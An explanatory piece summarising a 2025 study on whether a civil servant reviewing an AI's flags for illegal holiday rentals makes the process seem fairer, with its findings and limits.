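People may accept a decision more readily because a person took part in it, whether or not that person improved it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out property to holidaymakers, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants.

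Each participant read about one version of the system. In some versions, the AI evaluated a reported property and its result triggered a warning letter. In others, the AI flagged the property and a civil servant used their judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The versions also differed in whether the AI followed rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

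Participants thought the AI and civil servant together were more able, benevolent and honest than the AI alone. They also rated the process as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, and the analysis suggested this was because they saw the decision-maker as more capable and more honest. Even with a civil servant involved, the decision-maker scored slightly below neutral for benevolence. Whether the AI used rules or probabilities made no clear difference by itself, although most interviewees had wanted to know exactly which rule they had broken.

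Two earlier studies, in which a person supervised the AI's decisions or stepped in when its confidence was low, found no such preference for human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because in their study a civil servant made every final decision and the AI only advised. If so, an agency would gain little goodwill by adding a supervisor who rarely intervenes.

The experiment measured reactions to a hypothetical letter, and a warning about a holiday flat is minor compared with losing a benefit. Participants also read that the civil servant would use independent judgement, but they could not see whether the official would in practice approve every flag. An agency with a careless reviewer could give the public the same description and might well get the same ratings, until enough people compared their letters.
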